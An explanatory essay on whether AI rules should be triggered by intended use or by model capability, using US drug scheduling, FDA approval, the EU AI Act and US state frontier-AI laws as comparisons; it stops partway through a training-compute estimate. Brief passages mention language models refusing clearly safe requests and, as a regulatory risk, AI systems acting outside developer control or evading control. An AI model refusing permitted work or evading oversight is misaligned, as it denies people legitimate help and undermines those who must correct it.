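# Regulating AI by Capability or by Intended Use: Lessons from Drug Scheduling

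## Two ways to trigger oversight, and how drug schedules combine them

Few AI rules cover every system, so lawmakers have to pick a trigger, the fact about a system or its maker that makes a rule apply. The two main candidates are what people use the system for and what its underlying model can do.

Drug law has dealt with a similar choice for over fifty years. The US Controlled Substances Act (CSA) of 1970 divides psychoactive drugs into five classes, called schedules, each with its own controls and penalties. A drug's schedule depends on both how dangerous it is and whether it has an accepted medical use. The analogy between drugs and AI models is loose in places, but the CSA has a much longer record than AI law.

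A *use trigger* is a rule that applies because of the purpose or setting of an AI system's use. For example, *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists an Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring among the state responses to biased automated decisions. An employer who screens job applicants with a model has to consider that law, but someone who plans a holiday with the same model does not.

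A *capability trigger* is a rule that applies because of what a model can do. Regulators can measure capability directly, by testing, or through a proxy such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, was an example. It required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report certain test results to the government (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*).

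A rule can also have an *entity trigger*, meaning that it applies because of who the developer is. For example, a law might bind only companies above a set annual revenue. Such a law would cover every model a large company makes, including its weakest, but no model from a small company, however capable.

The choice between the two triggers is hardest for a general-purpose model, which can perform many tasks and which companies can build into many products. The same model can teach a pupil fractions, write a firm's payroll software and help an intruder look for flaws in a hospital's network. A use trigger works poorly here because the developer cannot list the uses in advance and the intruder will not declare one. A capability trigger applies before anyone uses the model, but it also subjects the pupil and the payroll programmer to rules that lawmakers wrote with the intruder in mind.

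Developers also can't easily remove the dangerous capability, because defenders need to find flaws in code too. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that restricting offensive capabilities may degrade beneficial ones, citing a benchmark on which language models sometimes refused clearly safe requests because the wording touched on a sensitive topic. According to Carpenter and Ezell, "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models, usually has general-purpose functionality and capabilities open to misuse. If they are right, this problem is most acute for the models of greatest concern to regulators.

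### The findings and factors of the Controlled Substances Act

Drugs present a version of this difficulty, because a painkiller that a surgeon needs can also kill. Congress stated in the opening lines of the CSA that many of these drugs are necessary to health and that their improper use seriously damages it. Earlier federal law was a patchwork of taxes, import controls and criminal statutes. The 1970 legislation replaced nearly all of it with one framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), a legal overview for members of Congress.

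The Attorney General has delegated the power to schedule drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Before placing a drug in a schedule, the DEA normally has to make three findings about it, listed in section 812(b) of the U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024).

The first finding is the drug's potential for abuse, which is the CSA's main measure of danger and which Congress did not define. The second is whether the drug has a "currently accepted medical use in treatment in the United States". The third differs by schedule. For Schedule I it is a lack of accepted safety even under medical supervision, and for Schedules II to V it is the degree of physical or psychological dependence that abuse may lead to.

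The schedules rank drugs' potential for abuse mostly by comparison, with no unit or absolute threshold. Schedules I and II both cover drugs with "a high potential for abuse". Schedule III drugs have less potential than those in I and II, Schedule IV drugs have a low potential relative to Schedule III, and Schedule V drugs have a low potential relative to Schedule IV.

In making these findings the Attorney General must consider eight factors, which section 811(c) lists:

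1. the drug's potential for abuse, either in itself or compared with other drugs;
2. any scientific findings about its pharmacological effects;
3. the state of scientific knowledge about the drug;
4. how people have abused it in the past and how they abuse it now;
5. how widespread, long-lasting and serious that abuse is;
6. any risk to public health;
7. its liability to cause psychic or physiological dependence;
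8. whether it is an immediate precursor (roughly, the last chemical ingredient) of a drug already under control.

This list includes two kinds of evidence. Pharmacological effect, dependence liability and precursor status are properties of the molecule, and a laboratory could in principle study them before anyone sold the drug. The history, pattern and scope of abuse depend on what people have done with the drug, so a drug without users has no record of them. Congress did not weight the eight factors or give a rule for getting from them to the three findings. *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design* (Lawrence and Pozen, 2026) cites a government memorandum, in circulation by 1976, whose writer found the factors mostly "vague and redundant".

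A drug's schedule determines which controls apply to it. DEA's public guide, *Drug Scheduling*, gives example drugs for each schedule. The Congressional Research Service describes the controls, and another section of the U.S. Code sets the limits on refills.

| Schedule | Required findings | Example drug | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High potential for abuse; no accepted medical use; no accepted safety under medical supervision | Heroin | No prescriptions; lawful only in federally approved research; annual production quotas; written order for each transfer; makers and distributors store it in a safe, steel cabinet or vault |
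| II | High potential for abuse; accepted medical use, perhaps with severe restrictions; risk of severe dependence | Oxycodone | Prescription with no refills; the same quotas, written orders and storage rules as Schedule I |
| III | Less potential for abuse than I and II; accepted medical use; risk of moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine | Prescription with at most five refills, all within six months; no production quotas |
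| IV | Low potential for abuse relative to III; accepted medical use; limited dependence relative to III | Valium | Same prescription limits as Schedule III |
| V | Low potential for abuse relative to IV; accepted medical use; limited dependence relative to IV | Cough medicine with a little codeine | Dispensing for a medical purpose only; the CSA does not demand a prescription, though other laws usually do |

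Marijuana used to be the usual example of a Schedule I drug, and the DEA's guide still lists it there. The Justice Department has since moved medical marijuana to Schedule III by a final order, the news site Marijuana Moment reported, so heroin is a safer example.

### Legitimate channels

The schedules' controls protect the "legitimate channels" through which psychoactive drugs can flow. A committee of the House of Representatives used that phrase in 1970 to explain what the CSA would establish and secure. Lawrence and Pozen counted more than 180 DEA notices in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that use it.

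In a legitimate channel, a manufacturer registered with the DEA sells to a registered distributor, which sells to a registered pharmacy. The pharmacy then supplies the drug to a patient with a prescription from a registered doctor. The patient is the only person in the chain who does not have to register. Everyone else must guard their stock against theft, take an inventory every two years and keep records of what comes in and goes out. They must also tell the DEA about suspicious orders, such as those of unusual size or frequency. These rules are meant to prevent diversion, the movement of a lawful drug to unauthorised users or purposes.

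Criminal law applies outside the chain. Simple possession of a controlled drug without authorisation can bring up to a year in prison. Distributing large quantities of certain drugs, including heroin (Schedule I) and cocaine (Schedule II), carries ten years to life.

The DEA decides who may hold the drugs, but doctors mostly decide who gets them. Lawrence and Pozen write that registration is demanding for bulk manufacturers but close to a formality for physicians, because the Justice Department has to register most state-licensed practitioners who apply. Congress generally did not tell doctors how to prescribe, and courts have resisted the DEA's attempts to do so. Congress made this arrangement when public trust in the medical profession was near its peak.

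The DEA estimated in 2010 that only about a tenth of all US prescriptions were for drugs controlled under the CSA.

### Five schedules, three models of control

Lawrence and Pozen, law professors at Emory and Columbia, argue that the five schedules contain only two models of drug control, and that a third covers unscheduled drugs. Schedule I prohibits drugs except for tightly limited research. Schedules II to V form a medical channel, in which people get access through a doctor. Unscheduled drugs belong to an ordinary market, where consumer protection and competition law apply and the DEA has no role.

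On this reading, Schedules II to V differ only in degree. Below Schedule II, refills get easier and quotas disappear. New manufacturers also face a lower bar: the Attorney General must find that registering a Schedule II manufacturer is consistent with the public interest, but has to register a manufacturer of Schedule III to V drugs unless doing so would be *inconsistent* with the public interest. These differences matter to a pharmaceutical company, but a patient with a prescription gets the drug either way. The boundaries with the largest consequences are those between Schedules I and II and between scheduled and unscheduled drugs.

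Schedules I and II share the same wording on abuse and differ chiefly in whether the drug has an accepted medical use. Fentanyl is many times more potent than heroin, but it is in Schedule II because doctors use it, while heroin is in Schedule I. The schedules therefore don't rank drugs by danger alone. The strictest class holds drugs that are both dangerous and medically unaccepted, and some drugs outside it are at least as deadly.

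Unscheduled drugs are not necessarily safer than scheduled ones. Congress exempted alcohol and tobacco by statute. The Congressional Research Service says both might otherwise qualify for control, and Lawrence and Pozen add that Congress did not explain why it left them out. Hemp is also exempt if its concentration of THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, stays below a set limit. A drug may therefore be unscheduled because officials examined it and found little to worry about, because nobody has examined it, or because Congress exempted it regardless of its effects.

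Lawrence and Pozen think three models are too few. In a shorter article in *Science*, Pozen and Lawrence (2026) argue that having only these three often forces regulators either to overcriminalise a drug or to leave its users exposed to commercial exploitation. Their main evidence is the opioid crisis, which involves both failures. It began in the 1990s with prescription painkillers that Purdue Pharma and other companies marketed aggressively. By the late 2000s, more than 20,000 Americans were dying of opioid overdoses each year. Regulators and police then restricted the medical supply, and many dependent users turned to illicit heroin and later to fentanyl. Deaths approached 80,000 in 2023.

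This is a reformers' account, and it puts more weight on the design of drug law than some others would. Lawrence and Pozen themselves cite research that traces the crisis to economic and social causes such as isolation and concentrated disadvantage. Still, the narrower point that a great deal of harm came from drugs supplied legally by licensed handlers at every step seems hard to dispute. Controls against diversion do little to prevent harm from authorised use.

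### How the CSA combines danger and use

The CSA starts out much like a capability trigger in AI regulation. It controls a substance regardless of who holds it or what they say it is for. Heroin is a Schedule I drug whether it is in a hospital, a university laboratory or a car.

Use then enters at two points. It enters when officials classify the drug, because accepted medical use is one of the three findings and can move a drug with a high potential for abuse from prohibition into the medical channel. The question there is about a whole substance: is there any use that medicine accepts? (How officials answer it is a matter of long dispute.)

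Intended use matters again each time a doctor writes a prescription. DEA regulations require the prescription to have a "legitimate medical purpose" and the practitioner to be acting in the usual course of professional practice. In *United States v. Moore* (1975), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may charge a registered doctor under the ordinary trafficking provisions when the doctor's conduct falls outside professional practice. The defendant had handed out large amounts of methadone after inadequate examinations, and the Court rejected his argument that registered practitioners faced a separate and milder set of penalties. Since *Ruan v. United States* (2022), prosecutors must also prove that the doctor knew the conduct was unauthorised or intended it to be. Prescribing the same drug under the same registration can therefore be lawful or criminal, depending on the purpose and what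 the doctor knew about it.

The CSA is therefore a hybrid. Officials first look at the substance and decide whether its distribution needs to be controlled. If it does, a trained professional who could lose their licence then assesses the particular use. Only medical and research uses count in a scheduled drug's favour, since the CSA makes nonmedical use a crime.

Much of this arrangement depends on the doctor. A government that wanted to restrict a capable AI model but still allow good uses would probably need someone in a similar position, who could tell a network defender's request from an intruder's. No established profession does this for general-purpose models.

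### Scheduling and approval

People who compare AI with drugs usually have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Congress in 2023 that the United States should create "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI", and Carpenter and Ezell list several similar licensing proposals. The FDA decides whether to approve a new medicine, which is a different activity from scheduling it.

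Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as selling the product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. A firm tests a new drug first in animals, then in a small trial for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and then in larger trials for safety and effectiveness in patients who have it. Finally, the firm sends a massive file to the FDA, which decides whether to approve that one product for the use the firm proposes.

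Intended use, the purpose a maker states for a product, matters from the start of this process. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA's governing statute, much of the definition of a "drug" depends on whether an article is *intended* to treat disease or affect the body. The Controlled Substances Act (CSA) covers any "drug or other substance" on its lists, including plants such as peyote, and a seller cannot avoid the law's controls by claiming another purpose.

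The defaults are also opposite. A firm may not market a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so the firm must produce the evidence, and delay keeps the product off the market. A new recreational drug is generally not controlled under the CSA until the DEA or Congress lists it, although a special rule covers some close chemical relatives of drugs in Schedules I and II. The burden is therefore on the government, and delay leaves the drug uncontrolled.

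The results differ too. Approval ends in a decision about a product, and the FDA can tailor the conditions to that product, such as by requiring particular warnings on the label. Scheduling puts a substance into a class whose controls Congress wrote in advance, and those controls bind everyone who handles it, including a person carrying a few grams. Many medicines go through both processes. A company that makes oxycodone has to satisfy the FDA that the product is safe and effective and the DEA that the supply is secure.

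For general-purpose models, drug scheduling looks like a closer comparison than FDA-style review in one respect. An FDA-style review tests a product against a proposed use, and the developer of a general-purpose model has no single use to propose. An official who schedules a drug asks what the substance can do, whether it has any accepted use, and which existing set of controls fits. Those questions at least make sense for a model that thousands of businesses will use for many purposes.

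Scheduling AI models would share a difficulty that Carpenter and Ezell raise about approving them. They observe that approval works for medicines partly because the regulator can identify the molecule it regulates, and they doubt that frontier AI offers anything as definite. Drug scheduling also depends on being able to identify what is regulated. A chemist can check whether a sample is heroin because heroin has a fixed chemical structure. But a developer can retrain a model and release it under the same name, and officials would then have to decide whether the old classification still applied.

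## Rules triggered by how an AI system is used

Use triggers mostly avoid this identification problem. If a law governs the screening of job applicants, an employer who uses software for that task has to comply, no matter which model or version the software runs on.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the largest law with rules triggered by use. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable. A system is a product people can use, such as a chatbot or a CV-screening tool, and a model is the trained component inside it. The rules triggered by use are among those for systems.

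### Prohibited and high-risk uses

Article 5 of the Act bans certain practices. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, and identifying people remotely in real time for police purposes in public places. Most of the bans apply to a task only when it is done for a particular purpose or in a particular setting. For example, police generally may not use live facial recognition in a city square, but the ban doesn't cover using facial recognition to unlock a phone.

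High-risk uses are legal but carry heavy obligations. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, such as some medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The law firm Arthur Cox lists them as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic practices. Typical examples are software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers.

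Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must use training data that meets quality criteria, write technical documentation, run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Systems that do only minor work in an Annex III area, such as a narrow procedural task, can be exempt. A provider that relies on the exemption must still register the system in an EU database, according to the law firm Cooley. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy notes that Annex III systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption.

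The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ninth prohibition and postponed the high-risk rules. The current dates are as follows.

| Class of use | Examples | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited, original eight | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or in education | Ban | 2 February 2025 |
| Prohibited, added in 2026 | "Nudification" apps; child sexual abuse material | Ban | 2 December 2026 |
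| High-risk, Annex III | CV sorting; exam scoring; credit scoring | Provider and deployer duties | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk, regulated products | AI safety component in robot-assisted surgery | Provider and deployer duties | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Transparency | Chatbots; deepfakes | Disclosure or labelling | 2 August 2026, with a grace period to 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older systems |
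| Minimal risk | Most other uses | No specific duties | Not applicable |

The high-risk rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Because the EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet, they have no enforcement record, and claims about how well they work are predictions.

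Colorado legislators took a similar approach in 2024. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe how the act in its original form set requirements for developers of "high-risk" systems across many fields. They explain that one law could sensibly cover all these fields because tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all help someone make a decision about a person, and so raise much the same worries about fairness, transparency and accountability. Such a law is broader than the Illinois hiring statute, but its rules are still triggered by how a system is used.

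### The maker's stated purpose

An AI system's class under the EU AI Act depends heavily on its "intended purpose". The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. It defines foreseeable misuse as falling outside that purpose. The provider also makes the first assessment of whether its system is high-risk, under the supervision of public authorities, so it has considerable control over how the system is classified.

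The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would reduce that control for general-purpose products. Suppose a company sells an assistant as useful for almost any office task, and its materials don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Under the draft, the assistant's intended purpose would include those uses, making it high-risk, particularly if its capabilities made such uses feasible and foreseeable. Disclaiming those uses in the terms of service would not help if the company's advertising promoted them.

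If the Commission keeps this passage, the EU's use trigger will work partly as a capability trigger, because the more a system can do, the more uses its maker has to rule out. The guidelines won't be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues expect them to influence regulators (*AI Act Update*, 2026). Some guidance seems necessary because, according to the think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), intended purpose is harder to discern for general-purpose systems and for agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

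The FDA applies an intended-use test to medical software, similar to its test for drugs. Whether a program is a medical device depends largely on whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress has excluded some software, such as apps that only encourage a healthy lifestyle. Under FDA regulations, intended use means the maker's "objective intent", which officials can infer from the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution.

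On that test, a notice that a chatbot does not give medical advice is evidence of intent but doesn't settle the question. The notice would do little to help a company that also advertised the chatbot for diagnosing rashes. A general chatbot is a harder case if many people ask it about their symptoms but its maker never mentions medicine, because the FDA would need other evidence of intent. The EU's draft guidelines seem stricter here, since they would count a maker's failure to exclude high-risk uses against it.

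### When a deployer changes the purpose

The EU Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a deployer. Deployers have lighter duties than providers, but a deployer becomes a system's provider if it changes the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 25* applies this rule to anyone who makes such a change, including to a general-purpose system.

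Suppose a recruitment agency licenses a writing assistant that its maker has clearly limited to drafting letters, then uses it to rank applicants. Because the agency has put the assistant to an Annex III use, it takes on the provider's duties. It would also take on those duties by putting its own name on a system that was already high-risk, or by substantially modifying one.

The assistant's maker stops being the provider of that specific system. It must normally still help the agency, and the 2026 amendments specify that this means supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving the agency access for testing. The maker can now be fined for failing to cooperate. But it does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

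Drug law has no close equivalent. A doctor who prescribes a medicine for a condition not listed on its label does not take on the manufacturer's duties.

### Reading emotion from a face

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation and see through a phone's camera. During the launch demonstration, a researcher turned on a phone camera and asked the model to guess their emotional state, which it did. The same day, the policy writer Dean Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* that this capability would be illegal in some settings in the EU.

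Article 5 bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The same model doing the same thing can therefore be banned in one setting and allowed in another. An employer who used it to watch staff for signs of boredom would break the ban. A shop that used it to read customers' faces would not, but the heavier duties would apply from December 2027 because emotion recognition is also on the high-risk list. Two friends trying it out at home would not break the ban either.

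Ball asked whether ChatGPT had become unlawful in European schools and workplaces because any user could try to infer people's emotions with it. The wording of Article 5 of the EU AI Act suggests it had not. The article bans selling a system "for this specific purpose" and using one that way, so a teacher who monitored pupils' moods with ChatGPT would break the law, but the school could still use ChatGPT for lesson plans.

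Ball also objected that people may lawfully read each other's faces, so there is no obvious reason to forbid software from doing it. This objection seems hasty, because the Act's recitals give two reasons for the ban that apply less to a colleague reading someone's face: the science behind emotion recognition is doubtful, and employers and schools have power over the people they would be watching.

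The EU's ninth prohibition considers more than a system's purpose. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The legal text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bars providers from selling a system intended to produce such content. It also bars them from selling a system whose design, training or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. For deployers, the prohibition depends only on the purpose for which they use the system.

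A rule triggered only by intended use would have covered an app sold for undressing people in photographs but not a general image generator that did the same on request. But lawmakers did not ban the capability itself. The regulation's recitals state that providers may keep developing it, and list measures, such as refusal training and output filters, that could prevent a system from producing the banned material.

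### The case for regulating use

The main argument for rules triggered by use is that harm depends on the context in which a system is used. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare a large Ford pickup with a small Fiat. The pickup is heavier and more powerful, but an experienced driver taking it through town at 10 miles an hour is less dangerous than a teenager driving the Fiat at 90.

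They argue that AI is similar. Bias, false statements and unreliable answers are common in models far too small to reach a compute threshold. A model trained mostly on medical literature from North American hospitals may do badly with records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, regardless of how much compute went into it. A weak system in a sensitive job may therefore do more harm than a powerful one that is never used outside the laboratory.

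Road law regulates both driving and vehicles, so the analogy supports less than Frazier and Reddie want. They point out that both sets of drivers have to obey the same speed limits, but American drivers of the heaviest trucks also need a special licence, and manufacturers have to meet safety standards before anyone drives the vehicle.

Frazier and Reddie's own proposal also focuses on the model. They want developers to disclose where training data came from, how old it is and which fields it covers, so that an industry body or a government centre could rate models for particular tasks, much as a ratings board does for video games. Such disclosure could work well for a specialised medical model, but would probably reveal less about a model trained on a large share of the internet. They accept that compute can be a useful secondary trigger for closer scrutiny.

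Another argument for regulating use applies to models whose developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone can copy and alter such a model, and the developer cannot recall it or see what people do with it, so the law can then regulate only the people who use or adapt it. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argued that the creator of a model can no more guarantee harmless use than the developer of a web browser or calculator could. But if nobody can recall a model, the last chance to control it is before release, which also supports checks on capability.

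Howard also argued that if makers were liable for every misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would build models. The venture capital firm a16z similarly warns that rules on model development would burden "Little Tech". It has a stake in the outcome because it invests in AI companies, but the point about fixed legal costs is reasonable.

Use triggers can still burden small companies. A three-person firm that sells a CV-sorting tool in the EU will have the duties of a high-risk provider, with somewhat simpler paperwork. A capability trigger that covered only frontier models would not apply to that firm. Small sellers of applications may therefore do better under a capability trigger, even though use triggers protect small developers of models.

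a16z also conflates two kinds of rule that Ball separates. The firm compares AI to a hammer, arguing that the law punishes an attacker whatever the weapon and has no special regime for making hammers. This supports what Ball calls conduct-level regulation, under which fraud is illegal whatever technology is used. A use trigger imposes extra duties on people who use AI for a listed task, even if they harm nobody. Ball favoured conduct rules and thought the EU's use rules were a mistake. People who want to "regulate use, not models" may therefore disagree about whether they want the EU Act or no AI statute at all.

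### Which older tools fail for general-purpose models

Regulators designed many of their tools for task-specific AI, systems trained to make one kind of prediction. Wang and colleagues examine what happens when those tools are applied to general-purpose models.

Among the requirements triggered by use, audits and impact assessments are the hardest to apply to general-purpose models, which have no single task to test. An evaluator of a credit-scoring system knows what it should predict and can compare its predictions with known outcomes in past cases held back from training. This test covers the system's intended use, and another evaluator can repeat it and get the same result. Evaluators of general-purpose models instead use benchmarks of broad abilities such as reasoning, which often don't resemble what people do with the models. Results can also change with the wording of a prompt or with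 fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular job.

Disclosure rules can fail for a similar reason. A New Mexico bill would have required disclosure of the sources or owners of the datasets behind a system and the "factors in the data" that produced its outputs. Wang and colleagues argue that the requirement suits a system with an identifiable dataset and a set of input variables, but not a general-purpose model.

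Broad principles such as non-discrimination and a right to an explanation are also harder to apply to a general-purpose model. They suit tenant screening, but the same model may also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce code, and each use raises different concerns. Rules for the model as a whole have to leave out these details, so they rely mostly on technical properties such as size and training compute, which are easy to measure but often predict harm poorly. Wang and colleagues call such rules broad in scope but shallow in substance.

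They conclude that regulators should usually target applications and their consequences. The older tools are more useful for applications, because an employer's hiring system has a definite task even if a general-purpose model runs it. But an auditor would have to test the model together with the employer's instructions and procedures, and repeat at least part of the testing when any of these changed. An essay in Fortune (2026) also supports testing systems in use. It argues that no certificate issued before release could cover every tool and context a system will meet, some of which don't exist yet, and proposes continuous evaluation instead.

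### Objections to relying on use alone

In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published by openparliament.ca, Jérémie Harris raised the problem of unlisted uses. He said a tool like ChatGPT might be used in health care today and space exploration tomorrow, and called use-by-use regulation a losing game of whac-a-mole, at least for the more extreme risks.

The European Commission can add uses to the list in Annex III, and its draft guidelines would push makers to state which uses they exclude, but neither helps much with a use that nobody has thought of. A better argument is that the list doesn't have to be complete, because ordinary criminal and civil law still applies to unlisted uses. The list only has to identify uses that need extra precautions beforehand. This argument is persuasive for hiring and lending, but weaker where a single unlisted use could be catastrophic.

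Rules triggered by use can also cover a very wide range of activity. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in 2024 that regulating by use is often far broader than regulating a particular technology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz added that officials would have to check on everyone's use of everything, whereas a laboratory could handle rules about the technology by itself. That overstates the reach of the EU's rules, which impose no specific duties on most uses. But an authority that wants to know whether employers are using AI to monitor workers' emotions has to look inside workplaces, and there are far more employers than frontier developers.

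Ball replied that Hammond and Mowshowitz had confused use rules with conduct rules. A commenter, apparently Hammond, answered that conduct rules might well be better, but that this had little bearing on whether compute thresholds were a good way to pick out frontier laboratories for oversight. Ball's later work moved some way in that direction. In a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025), Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that a statute on frontier AI should use an entity trigger, covering large developers rather than models or uses.

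Use-based rules may also let the companies with the most control over a model escape responsibility for it. The recruitment agency that repurposed a writing assistant becomes the assistant's legal provider, but it didn't train the underlying model and may be unable to fix it. If the assistant's maker had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it would not have to hand over its documentation.

Wang and colleagues reply that a legal system can cope with long supply chains as long as someone is liable in the end. In US product liability, an injured person can sue every business in the chain, and the court leaves the businesses to sort out who pays. But Wang and colleagues doubt that this will go smoothly, because the law treats a component and the finished product as separate things, and fine-tuning blends them. Courts would need long and expensive inquiries to trace a fault. They also think model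 developers should keep some responsibility, since there are few of them and they control what they release. The EU Act addresses part of this gap with separate duties for makers of general-purpose models.

The most serious objection to use-based rules is that they miss harm that occurs before deployment or that no user intends. A thief might steal a model's weights before release, or a system might act outside its developer's control during testing. No deployer has chosen a use at that point, so nothing triggers the rules. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case*, an advocacy paper from the GPT-4 period, lists "rogue systems that evade control" among the risks that use-based rules miss. It proposes a central regulator with tiers of duties that increase with capability.

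Supporters of use rules can partly answer this by pointing to controls outside AI. Wang and colleagues trace the steps needed to make a biological weapon. Even with a capable model, a person must obtain materials, work in a laboratory, and grow and test the organism. Governments can screen sales of genetic material and license laboratories without regulating the model. But AI could weaken those barriers, for instance by finding a recipe that uses ingredients nobody controls. This chain of steps also begins with a person's malicious or irresponsible intention, so it poorly describes a system that causes harm on its own.

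Wang and colleagues generally prefer rules based on use, but they accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, under three conditions: rules that don't depend on the technology must be demonstrably impractical; the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself; and the rule's benefits must outweigh its drawbacks. They cite the precedent of nuclear safety, where regulators control materials and facilities in advance because the damage from a meltdown is irreversible. They suggest that AI-assisted biological weapons could justify similar treatment.

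## Rules triggered by what a model can do

Wang and colleagues would use rules based on a model's technical properties only as a last resort, but the EU and three US states have already adopted some. These rules mostly depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it is easier to measure than danger. In June 2026 the US federal government decided to test models directly, though only for their ability to hack. A rival proposal would regulate the companies that spend the most on developing AI, whatever their models can do.

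### Compute thresholds in the EU and the United States

The most advanced models go by several names, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns are not synonyms. Executive Order 14110 uses "dual-use foundation models," the EU AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk," and many researchers and laboratories use "frontier models."

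Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the Act defines these by reference to the most advanced models and not by a fixed figure. However, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

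The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the class, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, so a mediocre model with many customers could in principle qualify. Like the eight factors in the CSA, the Annex XIII criteria have no weights and mix things a laboratory could study with facts about what people have done.

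Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mostly documentation.

The American thresholds are higher. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, with a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California kept the 10^26 figure in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, the law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model.

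SB 53 bases its strictest duties on a developer's revenue as well as its models. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish a safety framework. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, it must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. That duty addresses some of the harm before deployment that rules triggered by intended use miss.

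New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 combine the same two thresholds as California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), while California allows 15 days. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls a first among the states.

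| Rule | Compute line | Other conditions | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | About 10^23 (Commission guidelines) | Must be able to generate text, speech, images or video | Documentation |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25, rebuttable | Commission can designate models below the line | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequence models | None | Reports of test results to the government |
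| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | Transparency reports; safety framework for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | Safety framework; independent audits from 2028 |

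### A worked estimate

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate its training compute with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

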